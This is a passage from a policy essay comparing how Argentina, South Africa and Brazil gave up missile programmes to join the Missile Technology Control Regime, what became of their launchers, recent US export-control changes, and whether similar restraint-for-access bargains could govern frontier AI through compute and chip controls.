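But the United States was partly responsible for the losses it predicted. Chow estimated that Brazil would lose $600 million more on the larger programme if the United States refused to license technology to it, and he recommended refusing partly for that reason. Sokolski acknowledged that no American launch company would have broken even without the US government's funding of rocket development. Counting development costs, every country with a launcher had subsidised it, usually for reasons other than profit.

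Besides answering the prestige argument, Chow countered the self-sufficiency argument by noting that a small launcher could not reach the high orbit where communications satellites work. He did not count a spy satellite as a benefit, although launching one had been the programme's original purpose. South Africa had claimed that the rocket was a commercial venture and could not easily go back to defending it as a military one, which left it vulnerable to the economic argument.

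### How much the argument decided

Sokolski had commissioned the RAND study, opposed the rival policy and taken part in the talks, so he was describing his own success. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Chronology* (2011) gives much the same account of the negotiation, but it cites his essay and so cannot independently confirm it. Sokolski also gets some details wrong. He calls Robert Gates the national security adviser, when Gates was the deputy, and he writes that Argentina was about to send Condor boosters to Iraq, although Iraq had withdrawn its money in 1989.

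Other sources support his claim that American pressure was decisive. Western diplomats told reporters so when South Africa cancelled the launcher, and the 2010 history reaches the same conclusion. The South African government gave commercial reasons, citing a review by Denel, but Sokolski also quotes Botha as giving a political one, that the purpose was to "allay suspicions" about ballistic missiles.

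The diplomats emphasised that Washington did not want a future African National Congress (ANC) government to control the technology, a possibility Sokolski mentions only as a danger. The ANC had old friendships with Libya and Cuba and expected to win South Africa's first democratic election, soon to be held. One diplomat thought South Africa was only about a year from perfecting a missile with a range of more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km). The diplomats spoke anonymously, but the approaching election explains why Washington did not simply wait for the launcher programme to go bankrupt.

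Sokolski also says little about the loss of Israel's help. A spokesman for a group of South African scientists later claimed that 200 of their countrymen had worked on missiles in Israel between 1989 and 1992. Without a partner that had already built the same rocket, South Africa faced higher costs and a greater risk of failure, much as Argentina did when its European suppliers left.

He reports that International Monetary Fund officials warned South Africa that its loans would be at risk. This is plausible, because the government badly needed foreign capital, but he is the only source for it.

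South Africa seems to have accepted the economic argument slowly and only in part. In October 1992, when Somchem tested its motor, a government minister was still talking of foreign interest in the programme. As late as March 1993, the State Department was urging South Africa to reconsider it. Poor prospects can explain why the government stopped paying for the rocket, but not why it destroyed the means of building another, which would have cost little to leave idle. South Africa did that because Washington had made it a condition of membership.

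### From cancellation to admission

South Africa announced the end of the launcher on 30 June 1993. The government's statement on joining the regime, the SA Communication Service's *South Africa Becomes a Member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (1995), gives the date as 30 June 1995, but this must be a misprint. News agencies reported the decision in 1993, and a British minister told Parliament in March 1994 that South Africa had made significant progress towards adopting the guidelines (Hansard, 1994). The statement also uses the phrase "as far back as", which would be odd for an event eleven weeks earlier. Some accounts date the cancellation to 1994, perhaps because the dismantling and the agreement with Washington came that year.

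A week before the announcement, de Klerk's government enacted a law creating a civilian council to oversee space affairs, according to the text in UNOOSA's *Selected Examples of National Laws Governing Space Activities*. So South Africa, like Argentina and Brazil, set up a civilian space body while changing its missile policy.

The Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act followed in August 1993. It created another council to license sensitive trade and made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles to deliver them. It went further than Argentina's decree, which covered only exports. Detailed regulations for missile technology appeared on 14 October 1994.

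By then Nelson Mandela's ANC-led government had taken office, and it carried out the policy it had inherited. The US Department of State's *US and South Africa Sign Missile Non-Proliferation Agreement* (1994) describes two documents the countries signed in Pretoria on 3 October. In one, South Africa agreed to follow the MTCR's export guidelines. The other, a joint statement, listed the steps South Africa would take to end its Category I programme, including the launcher.

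The agreement also allowed South Africa to import foreign launchers temporarily and launch them from its own soil, if both governments agreed that this would not contribute to proliferation. South Africa could therefore keep operating its launch range without making rockets. In 1999 its foreign ministry was still advertising launch support for foreign space agencies and satellite operators.

The MTCR's annual meeting opened in Stockholm the day after the signing. According to the regime's statement on the meeting, members agreed in principle to early South African membership. In November South Africa's Council for Non-proliferation reported that the United States would welcome a formal application. South Africa applied in December and became a member nine months later. As with Argentina, the main negotiation was with the United States, and the other members followed its lead.

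### What South Africa destroyed

Houwteq took apart its remaining RSA components and collected technical files from its subcontractors. Somchem disposed of leftover propellant and motor casings. Denel demolished the large X-ray equipment it had used to inspect motors, the same kind Argentina had tried to keep for civil use.

The most important step was disabling the deep casting pits at Somchem's factory in Somerset West, near Cape Town, where workers poured propellant into the upright casings of large motors. Contractors used American money to cut out the pits' steel parts and seal the pits with concrete. In November 1994 the State Department committed another $500,000 to remove the buildings at Rooi-Els, where Somchem had tested motors on the ground. The Rooi-Els site became a nature reserve.

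The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists the dismantling by Houwteq, Somchem and Denel under the June 1993 announcement and has a separate entry for the sealing of the casting pits in January 1994. The work as a whole took about two years. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports* says South Africa demolished its key rocket sites in the summer of 1995, just before it joined the regime. André Buys, who sits on a committee of the country's non-proliferation council, gave similar dates in a talk reported in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Visit of Air Force Base Swartkop, South Africa* (2025). One RSA-3 survives in the museum at the base.

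International inspectors had checked South Africa's nuclear sites, but there is no public record of a similar inspection of its rocket plants. The United States had agreed the steps in writing and paid for some of the work, so it was well placed to check whether the pits had been filled with concrete. It was less likely to know whether a subcontractor had kept copies of its drawings. Houwteq had also locked the files away instead of burning them, which made that step easier to reverse.

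Botha's worry about unemployed engineers proved reasonable. In March 1994 sixteen scientists from the weapons programmes threatened to reveal secrets unless they received $1 million in unemployment benefits. Armscor obtained a court order to silence them, and argued that their disclosures could endanger the talks on joining the MTCR. Within a year of the cancellation, reports that South African rocket and nuclear experts were offering their services in the Middle East worried American officials. Sokolski was right that South Africa could move its engineers to other work, but neither government had arranged that work.

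### Better trade, except for the arms makers

In June 1994, before South Africa had finished dismantling its launcher programme, the United States moved it to the same export status as Hungary and the Czech Republic, which made it easier for South Africa to buy advanced technology. The South African government expected MTCR membership to open joint ventures for its defence companies too.

The companies that had run the missile programme benefited least. In 1991 an American grand jury indicted Armscor, Kentron and a private firm, Fuchs Electronics, for smuggling American military technology during the arms embargo. The State Department barred them from the American arms trade in 1994, and extended the ban to Denel because it regarded Denel as Armscor's successor. Denel's managing director called this "totally unfair", and its chairman complained that the ban also hurt sales in other countries.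 Mandela spent two years trying to get the restrictions lifted.

In February 1997 Armscor pleaded no contest, and the court fined it and a subsidiary a combined $1.5 million. A year later, the South African Department of Foreign Affairs' *Normalization of Defence Trade Between SA and the US* (1998) announced that Washington had suspended the ban after American experts approved new compliance programmes at the companies. According to the South African Government, the United States did not fully lift the ban until 2004, eleven years after South Africa gave up the launcher.

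The ban was a penalty for smuggling, and no published document offered to lift it in return for South Africa giving up the launcher. When Botha asked in Cape Town what his country would get, Clarke mentioned only membership and an end to isolation. South Africa received both, so Washington had not broken a promise.

### Three bargains side by side

South Africa had the most advanced rockets of the three countries and got some of the strictest terms, so technical progress alone did not give a country bargaining power. De Klerk's government needed foreign investment and an end to sanctions, and it had little time left in office. South Africa's launcher was also harder to defend than Brazil's VLS, a public space project since 1979, because South Africa had copied a missile in secret and its commercial plan came late.

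Timing explains only part of the difference. In September 1993 President Clinton adopted the policy that new members had to abandon only "offensive" missiles, and South Africa signed its agreement a year later. The United States could have let South Africa restart the launcher, but still required the country to finish dismantling it. By then South Africa had publicly cancelled the project and begun sealing the casting pits, and no one in Mandela's government is known to have asked to revive it.

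The last row of the table counts from each government's public commitment to follow the MTCR's guidelines.

| | Argentina | South Africa | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it had | An unflown missile without working guidance; a complete factory for large solid motors | Flight-tested missile technology; a launcher in development; motor plants and a launch range | A launcher without complete guidance; research rockets; stalled missile projects |
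| What it gave up | The missile, its motors and guidance equipment, and missile work at the factory | All RSA missiles and launchers, and the plants for making and testing large motors | Three missile projects: SS-300, SS-600 and SS-1,000 |
| What it kept | Its satellite programme; a right to peaceful space technology in its own decree | The Overberg range; permission to import foreign launchers temporarily | The VLS launcher and the Alcântara launch centre |
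| What it received | NASA cooperation, attack jets, access to some US technology, membership | Better US trade status, money for demolition, membership | A US waiver of sanctions over Russian technology, membership |
| Who checked the hardware | The United States, with its own list of parts | The United States agreed the steps and paid for some of the work; no recorded international inspection | No recorded check |
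| Time to admission | 30 months | 26 months | 20 months |

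## What became of the civil launch plans

By the end of 2025, thirty years after Brazil and South Africa joined the MTCR, neither they nor Argentina had put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets. Brazil had kept its launcher and the other two had not, so the terms of entry alone cannot explain the result. All three countries have had satellites in orbit, launched on other countries' rockets.

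### Argentina's satellites

The 1991 agreements with NASA led to the SAC series of scientific satellites. An American Pegasus rocket carried the first, SAC-B, into orbit in November 1996 but failed to release it, and the satellite lost power within a day. The space shuttle *Endeavour* released SAC-A in December 1998. SAC-C, an Earth observation satellite, was launched from Vandenberg in California on 21 November 2000, although NTI dates the launch to December. SAC-D followed from the same base in June 2011, carrying the instrument for a NASA mission to measure the saltiness of the sea surface.

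Argentina then built two large radar satellites, SAOCOM-1A and 1B, which SpaceX launched in 2018 and 2020. They can measure soil moisture through cloud and in darkness, mainly to help farmers. Americas Quarterly's *Argentina’s Global Satellite Aspirations* puts the project's cost at $600 million and calls it a rare case of sustained strategic investment in Latin America. INVAP, the state company that had made the Condor II's first motor casings, was a main contractor. It also built two communications satellites that European rockets launched in 2014 and 2015.

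Depending on foreign rockets has caused Argentina some inconvenience. Spaceflight Now reported that the pandemic forced officials to postpone the launch of SAOCOM-1B in March 2020, and the satellite flew five months later. But no supplier is known to have refused Argentina a launch for political reasons. The next satellite, SABIA-Mar, which will study the sea, should fly in the first half of 2027, according to INVAP's *Argentina moves forward with the SABIA-Mar space mission* (2026).

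This is close to Chow's 1993 advice that countries build satellites and buy launches. Argentina has largely received the promised civil space cooperation on satellites.

### Tronador

President Menem, who had cancelled the Condor II, also started the search for a civil replacement. According to FAS, his defence minister, Oscar Camilión, said in March 1995 that Argentina was again studying its missile programme in the context of space exploration and within the MTCR's limits. In 1998 Menem founded VENG, a company controlled by the space agency CONAE, to develop a satellite launcher.

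For nine years VENG produced little more than calculations, according to *Probaron en secreto un cohete argentino*, a 2007 article in the Buenos Aires newspaper *La Nación*. In 2003 the economy ministry reported that the government had cancelled the launcher and the conversion of Falda del Carmen to give priority to satellites. An Argentine ambassador was chairing the MTCR that year.

President Néstor Kirchner revived the project in 2007 and issued a decree allowing scientists from public institutions to work on the launcher outside their normal hours, in return for a share of VENG's future profits. The company's budget for current spending that year was 900,000 pesos, or about $290,000. In early July its engineers launched the Tronador I, a liquid-fuelled rocket less than four metres long, from a site near Bahía Blanca on the second attempt. They tested it again on 16 May 2008, according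 to NTI, which calls the rocket a ballistic missile.

The Tronador II was meant to put more than 200 kg into orbit at 400 km. Any rocket that can do this is well inside the MTCR's Category I. *La Nación* mistakenly thought the design fell just within the international rules, presumably because 200 kg is less than the MTCR's threshold of 500 kg. Argentina was still free to build the rocket, but other members had reason to be careful about selling parts for it. Officers and defence ministry officials told the newspaper that they wanted nothing to do with the project.

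Two larger test vehicles then flew in 2014 and a third in 2017, according to Convergencia Latina's *Veng seeks to resume works this year at Punta Indio Space Center* (2022). The first barely left the pad, the second climbed about 2 km, and the third failed.

Aviacionline's *Tronador II, el lanzador satelital argentino, recibe financiación estatal* reports that in October 2022 President Alberto Fernández's government announced 9,730 million pesos for the first prototype. That was about $65 million at the official exchange rate, but prices in Argentina tripled the following year.

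By then the design had changed. The 2007 version would have burned hydrazine, which can stay in a rocket's tanks for long periods. VENG's *Presupuesto 2025* describes a series of three rockets, the largest of which will burn kerosene and liquid oxygen in both stages. Liquid oxygen boils away, so such a rocket would make a poorer missile. In March 2024 engineers completed a milestone on the second-stage engine. According to MundoGEO's *Tronador II launcher surpasses a new technological milestone* (2024), the engine has 36 injectors to mix the propellants, where earlier prototypes had one and five. The turbopump that will feed it was still in development.

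VENG's plan for 2025 included more design work on the smallest of the three rockets but no significant investment. The company expected about 18 billion pesos (roughly $18 million) from CONAE that year to cover satellite work and ground stations as well as the launcher. It still promised a launch within four years, as El Heraldo's *Una empresa del Estado argentino promete lanzar cohetes al espacio en 2029* reports.

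That date now looks very unlikely. President Javier Milei's government cut CONAE's budget from 70.0 billion pesos in 2025 to 42.0 billion in 2026, and then cut another 4.4 billion. These figures come from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de Resolución* (2026), in which two opposition deputies asked the government to explain itself. The deputies called this a fall of 53 per cent, but it is a fall of 46 per cent. They seem to have confused the share lost with the share that remained, just under 54 per cent. Inflation makes the real loss larger.

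The two deputies wrote that the government had dismantled the Tronador in practice. In a second *Proyecto de Resolución* (2026), five deputies repeated the state workers' union's claim that almost all the propulsion staff had resigned because the project had no funds. VENG denied that staff cuts had affected any of its current projects. The deputies and the union both oppose the government, but VENG's own budget makes their account more believable than the denial.

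Meanwhile the Air Force has returned to rocketry. In November 2026, *La Fuerza Aérea lanzó los cohetes “Cástor” y “Pólux”* (Fernández Mainardi, 2026) reported that the Air Force had launched two sounding rockets from a test centre on the Atlantic coast, after developing them in secret. CITEDEF, a military research institute, helped to build the motors. The Air Force said it wanted to consolidate a strategic capability in suborbital and orbital rockets. Developing small research rockets does not break the regime's rules, but Menem's 1991 decree was meant to end secret Air Force work on rockets.

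### Brazil's launcher and its base

Brazil kept its VLS rocket, but it never reached orbit. On its first flight, in November 1997, one of the four first-stage motors did not ignite, and controllers destroyed the rocket after about a minute. The second stage failed on the next flight, in December 1999. On 22 August 2003, three days before the scheduled third launch, a first-stage motor ignited on the pad at Alcântara while people were working around the rocket. The fire killed 21 engineers and technicians.

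Investigators could not establish exactly what set off the motor, though they suspected an electrical fault. They also found that years of low budgets and staff losses had weakened safety at the base. The government rebuilt the launch tower but abandoned the VLS in 2016 without attempting another orbital launch.

Its successor, the VLM, is a smaller solid-fuelled launcher that Brazil began developing with the German space agency. The partners first planned to fly it in 2015. Its motors came from Avibras, whose long-range missiles Brazil had given up in 1995. Avibras sought protection from its creditors in 2022. Meanwhile Brazil, like Argentina, has bought launches. An Indian rocket launched its Earth observation satellite Amazônia-1 in February 2021, and Brazil has booked a European rocket for the next satellite in the series.

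The United States continued to oppose a Brazilian launcher after Brazil joined the regime. In 2003 Brazil agreed with Ukraine to launch Ukrainian Cyclone-4 rockets from Alcântara. In a January 2009 cable, later leaked, the State Department told the US embassy in Brasília that the United States did not support Brazil's own launcher but did not object to a Ukrainian launch pad as long as Ukraine passed no rocket technology to Brazil. Brazil left the venture in 2015, before any launch.

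Alcântara's commercial prospects depended on a separate technology safeguards agreement with the United States. Most satellites contain American parts, and Washington does not let them go to a foreign launch site without such an agreement, which sets out how the host will keep its own people away from the equipment. Brazil and the United States signed one in April 2000. It created areas of the base that only people authorised by the Americans could enter, and barred Brazil from spending its launch income on developing rockets. Opponents in Brazil's Congress called these terms a surrender of sovereignty, and Congress never approved the agreement.

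The two governments signed a new version in March 2019, and this time Congress approved it within the year. The new text narrowed the ban on spending launch income so that it covered only MTCR Category I systems. Brazil could now put the money into satellites, the base or small research rockets, but it still could not use it to finish a launcher, because almost any rocket able to reach orbit is a Category I system.

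Innospace, a South Korean company, was the first to attempt an orbital launch from Alcântara under the new agreement. It had flown a suborbital test rocket there in March 2023. On 22 December 2025 it launched the HANBIT-Nano, which carried several small satellites and failed about half a minute after lift-off. Innospace said it would try again in 2026. Brazil has therefore begun hosting other countries' rockets before producing an orbital rocket of its own.

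### South Africa after the launcher

South Africa's launcher program ended before the country had a satellite to launch. Students and staff at Stellenbosch University built its first satellite, the 64 kg SUNSAT, which NASA launched free of charge in February 1999 because it carried American experiments. A Russian rocket launched the next, SumbandilaSat, in 2009. South Africa created a national space agency the following year, and universities and private firms around Cape Town have since built a series of small satellites.

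The Overberg test range survived and earns money by testing missiles and aircraft for South African and foreign customers, but it has not become the commercial launch site that the 1994 agreement with Washington allowed for. Current launcher work is at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, which has been developing a small liquid-fuelled engine for a future satellite launcher. In March 2021 its Phoenix research rocket, launched from Overberg, reached an altitude of almost 18 km, a good result for a university. South Africa is still far from the capability it gave up with the RSA series, which flew 1,450 km in 1989.

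### What held the launchers back

Export restrictions clearly delayed the VLS before 1995, but they explain its later failures less well. Guidance was the most tightly controlled technology, but the 1997 and 1999 flights failed because of the motors and stages, and the 2003 accident was a failure of ground safety. The restrictions could still have contributed indirectly, since money spent replacing foreign parts was not available for tests. However, the launcher did no better after Brazil joined the regime and the embargo eased.

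Renouncing the Condor II did more damage to Argentina's civil launch plans than later export refusals did. Abel (2026), in *El Proyecto espacial Tronador, una asignatura pendiente de Argentina*, defends the Tronador project's cost by pointing out that the country had no experience of large liquid-fuelled engines, turbopumps or very cold propellants, and no test stands for them. This is largely true, partly because Argentina's expertise had been in the solid motors it gave up. Its engineers had to start again with a politically safer technology.

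Abel also argues that non-proliferation rules block key technologies, but doesn't name any sale that was refused. In the cables that Blinder cites, American officials objected to the launcher, but nothing they did could have slowed the project as much as a budget of $290,000, a cancellation by Argentina's own economy ministry, or the loss of the propulsion team.

Critics of the Tronador ask why Argentina cannot work as fast as a private company. Abel answers that SpaceX inherited trained engineers, test sites and suppliers that the American government had paid for over decades. He also says that NASA had awarded the company $1.878 billion in contracts before its first rocket reached orbit, but NASA awarded $1.6 billion of that three months after the flight. Still, he is right that even a private launcher needs large and steady public spending, which neither Argentina nor Brazil provided.

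South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001. The United States would not help it build a launcher, so it turned to Russia, another member. A Russian company supplied the complete first stage of the Naro rocket, which failed in 2009 and 2010 and reached orbit in January 2013. South Korea then spent nearly 2 trillion won, about $1.6 billion, on the Nuri, a larger and entirely domestic launcher that reached orbit in June 2022. A rich country with a consistent policy could overcome the restrictions in about twenty years. South Korea's experience suggests that money mattered more than export controls, although Russia's help gave it a start that Argentina never had.

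### Did the early renouncers pay more?

| Country | Joined | What it kept | First satellite launched on its own rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | No missile or launcher | None |
| South Africa | 1995 | No missile or launcher | None |
| Brazil | 1995 | Its launcher | None by the end of 2025 |
| Ukraine | 1998 | Scud missiles and a launcher industry | Inherited working launchers |
| South Korea | 2001 | Missiles with a range of up to 300 km, and the right to build launchers | 2013, with a Russian first stage; 2022 without |
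| India | 2016 | Nuclear-armed missiles and launchers | 1980 |

Later entrants got better terms. Ukraine had inherited Soviet factories that made intercontinental missiles and launchers. The United States wanted it to give up its Category I missiles, but Ukraine refused. In March 1998 the United States dropped its objection to Ukrainian membership after Ukraine agreed not to supply turbines for a nuclear power station in Iran. That concession allowed Ukraine to keep its Scuds and its launchers.

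South Korea was an American ally facing a hostile neighbour with many missiles. The United States had limited the range of South Korea's missiles since 1979, and relaxed the limit to 300 km just before South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. It raised the limit again in 2012 and ended it in 2021.

India got the best terms of all, since the members admitted it in June 2016 without asking it to give up any missile. But in 1992, when India was still outside the regime, the United States had imposed sanctions on its space agency for contracting with Russia to buy liquid-hydrogen engines and the technology to make them. Russia then sold India finished engines but withheld the technology. India first flew its own version successfully in January 2014, more than twenty years after signing the contract.

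The order of entry is only part of the explanation. India and Ukraine had working rockets that no one could realistically take away, and South Korea had an alliance. Argentina had a bankrupt project and needed its creditors, so its bargaining position would probably have been weak in 1998 too. Even so, a government looking at this record in the 2000s could reasonably conclude that it would do better to finish its missile before applying.

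Argentina's loss from giving up its programme early is harder to measure. Brazil's record suggests that keeping a launcher programme would not have been enough to put an Argentine rocket into orbit. Argentina gave up a working factory, the experience of its staff and a chance of building a solid-fuelled launcher in the 1990s. That chance was probably small, given what its governments later spent on the Tronador. South Africa may have lost more, because its rockets had already flown.

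### Washington loosens its policy

The American policy of September 1993 of not encouraging new launchers, even in member states, lasted for more than thirty years. Vann Van Diepen, a former senior official in the State Department's non-proliferation bureau, writes in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that in practice "new" meant any launcher programme that Washington had not supported before 1987. American firms could therefore generally export controlled launcher parts only to Japan and the European Space Agency.

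President Biden changed this on 3 January 2025. His memorandum is classified, as Defense Daily's *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS* reported, but the White House published a summary. Officials may now approve exports of Category I launcher parts and technology case by case to "select and vetted" partners, for both government and commercial buyers. They may also approve exports of some military missiles to partners with strong export controls. The summary does not name the partners, and Van Diepen thinks they can include countries outside the regime. The ban on exporting complete plants remains, and the United States will still generally not support military missiles in countries outside the regime.

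The policy's supporters argue that the old approach had turned a presumption of denial into a flat refusal. In *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (2025), Sean Wilson, who had directed international space policy at the White House, and Clayton Swope note that the regime's Guidelines promise not to impede national space programmes, and that the United States had hardly ever acted on that promise. They argue that other members never adopted such a strict reading, so American firms lost sales and allies such as South Korea came to depend on Russian suppliers.

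Two former members of the National Security Council staff, Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, add a security argument in *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They think allies with strong conventional missiles will be less tempted to build nuclear weapons. They also point out that North Korea and Iran developed missiles despite the regime, and that there are nine nuclear-armed states, the same number as when the regime began in 1987. The unchanged total hides both a success and a failure of non-proliferation, because South Africa has since left the group and North Korea has joined it.

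Van Diepen objects that the policy undermines the principle that launchers and missiles are interchangeable. The United States has used that principle to persuade other countries to oppose Iranian and North Korean launchers. If American firms can sell launcher parts to a friendly country outside the regime, Russia or China can describe sales to their own friends in the same way. He also expects the exports to create foreign competitors for American launch companies.

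The engineering supports his argument, but the United States had never applied the principle consistently. It exported to Europe and Japan throughout and tolerated Brazil's VLS in 1995. Russia had also used its own discretion to sell South Korea a complete rocket stage long before Biden's memorandum. The new policy widens an existing exception and makes it more public, which probably weakens the American case against Iran, though it is hard to say by how much.

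Vaddi and Craft answer the point about competitors by saying that the space industry is growing and American companies already import many foreign parts. Those imports show that the companies can tolerate foreign suppliers, but not that they would welcome foreign competitors.

Flatoff wrote in *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (March 2025) that nobody yet knew what President Trump would do with the new guidelines. Trump took them further in *The National Space Transportation Policy* (White House, 2026), which he signed on 20 August. He gave the State and Commerce departments 120 days, until 18 December 2026, to update their export policies and controls so that American firms could sell more launch technology to allies and partners. The updates must be consistent with non-proliferation interests, but the policy's stated aim is to promote exports.

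So far the changes have had little effect in practice. In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, Wilson complained that the detailed regulations companies must follow still largely reflected the old approach. The departments had published draft rules in 2024, and industry criticised the State Department's draft for ignoring what foreign competitors already sold.

Argentina and Brazil could benefit from the change. Wilson and Swope want Washington to favour countries that American law treats as major non-NATO allies, a status Argentina has had since 1998 and Brazil since 2019. But the published policy names neither country, and a licence to buy engine parts is of little use to a company that has lost most of its engine builders. The American government would not be the first customer for an Argentine launcher either, because Trump's policy requires American government satellites to fly on American-made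 rockets, with a few exceptions for joint missions and experiments.

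## Would the same bargain work for frontier AI?

Since 2023, researchers have published several schemes in which states would accept limits on AI development in return for chips, markets or finished models. The most detailed borrow from nuclear treaties, the Cold War embargo committee COCOM, and the bodies that regulate aviation and shipping. None uses the MTCR as its model, although the missile cases are closer than most precedents to the proposed exchange, in which a state stops building a machine and buys the service from someone else.

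### Proposals that trade restraint for access

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed the mildest scheme, in which an International AI Organization would certify that countries, rather than companies, met minimum standards for overseeing AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. A state that joined would give up the freedom to leave its AI companies unregulated. It would keep the companies, including any that trained frontier models, and all its military AI, which the scheme doesn't cover. In return it would get access to the other members' markets and perhaps to their chips. The organisation would be modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and combating money laundering.

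*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) added an explicit reward. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, deny chips and large-scale cloud computing to non-members, and share the benefits of safe systems with states that would otherwise gain little. The reward could be subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. A member would keep a regulated AI industry, but would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software if it broke the rules. O'Keefe drew loosely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, and thought the scheme might start as a new COCOM. He also warned that a state might collect chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and then leave.

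Only the third scheme would make states stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want to prevent AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task because they think it would plausibly lead to human extinction. The United States and China would run the treaty, each with a veto.

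The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³ FLOP. Within 120 days, each state must bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into a declared, monitored site.

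In return, members may continue to own AI chips and run existing models. Chip sales to members get a "presumption of approval", while sales to outsiders get a "presumption of denial", a phrase close to the MTCR's wording for Category I goods. Chipmaking machines are harder to get, even for members, because Washington and Beijing must both approve each transfer. Membership gives a state no right to use a model it did not train without the owner's permission. Argentina likewise gained no claim to other members' technology when it joined the MTCR in 1993. Scher and colleagues cite COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for their export controls, but not the MTCR.

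A related proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would let a country import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency found that the country complied with safeguards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses how such limits should end. It recommends a fixed period of restraint. A new organisation would be set up at the start of the period and, at the end, would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits.

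### The missile bargain, part by part

None of these proposals compares itself with the missile bargain in detail, so both the pairings and the judgements in this table are inferences.

| Missile bargain | AI counterpart | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Building launchers, or buying launches | Training frontier models, or using existing ones | Close for training, poor for using |
| A limit of 500 kg and 300 km | A limit on training computation | Poor, because methods improve |
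| Guidance systems and large motors | AI chips and rented computing power | Close |
| Airframes, casting pits and mixers | Data centres | Fair, and data centres are easier to convert |
| Drawings and software | Model weights and training code | Poor, because a copied model works at once |
| Engineers' experience | Researchers' know-how | Close |
| Satellites built with NASA | Access to models | Worth more, but easier to cut off |

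### Using a model and buying a launch

When Argentina bought a launch from SpaceX, it got a satellite in orbit but nothing that would help it build a missile, whereas a state that runs someone else's AI model gets the capability itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, cites a case from late 2025 that the American AI company Anthropic disclosed. A Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with the group's own software around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A state that gives up training its own models therefore gives up less than Argentina did, and its promise adds less to the other members' safety.

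Using a model may also help train the next one. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up dangerous AI research much. Models have improved a lot since then. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends, as a first line of defence, preventing the development of AI that can automate restricted research. If states already have such a model, a rule that bans training but permits use no longer separates dangerous activities from harmless ones.

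Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no counterpart among missiles. Estimates of how far they trail the leading models are rough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the open-source community perhaps several months behind the frontier. Finke puts China, where many of the best open-weight models come from, about seven months behind the United States. RUSI cautions that the evidence for such figures is contested. The gap may not matter much for most purposes, since ORF Middle East, a think tank, judged that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business work at a fraction of the price of American ones.

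This makes it easier for a state to give up training, but it also leaves a sponsor with less to offer. If a government can run a good model from last spring for almost nothing, the sponsor can tempt it only with the latest models and chips. An effective treaty would also shrink the open-weight fallback. MIRI's draft would stop anyone from training new models above the limit, and O'Keefe would extend export controls to the weights of high-risk models. Members would then have to rely on the models they had already downloaded.

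### A limit that loses its meaning

The MTCR's range limit means the same today as it did in 1987, because the speed a warhead needs to travel 300 km has not changed. A fixed limit on computation would allow more capable AI over time, because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴/3ⁿ FLOP after n years to hold ability constant.

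If the compute needed to match such a model fell threefold each year, it would fall a hundredfold, to 10²² FLOP, in about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, can do that much computation in about a week. So a little over four years after the treaty took effect, anyone with $500,000 worth of chips could match a model that was at the legal limit on the first day.

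The draft deals with this by banning research into better training methods and by letting its technical body lower the limits. The MTCR has never needed such a ban, and its technology controls exclude basic research. An AI regime would have to restrict what scientists may study, a much larger demand than any Argentina faced.

If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading models, a sponsor's promise of access to one closed model would lose most of its value within a year or two. To be worth much, the promise would have to cover whatever model was best at the time.

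Governments do not yet agree on how to define the models they want to control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) studied jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Seventeen had defined the class of models they regulate, but only the European Union and South Korea included a number in their definitions. The other fifteen relied on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. The MTCR's founders, by contrast, started with a single list and one pair of thresholds.

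### Chips, data centres, files and people

The Condor II's engineers could not solve the problem of guidance, which also delayed Brazil's VLS, partly because few companies sold guidance systems and their governments could refuse a licence. AI chips come from even fewer companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines this requires. Sales records could give inspectors something like the list of Condor parts that Washington used in 1993. Argentina's propellant mixers could have served for decades, but chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that kept its data centre would still have to return to the suppliers.

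A supplier can also rent out computing power over the internet, which it could never do with a rocket motor. Because the supplier keeps the machine and can stop the service at once, rented computing is a safer reward than chips for a regime's members to offer, but less secure for the recipient.

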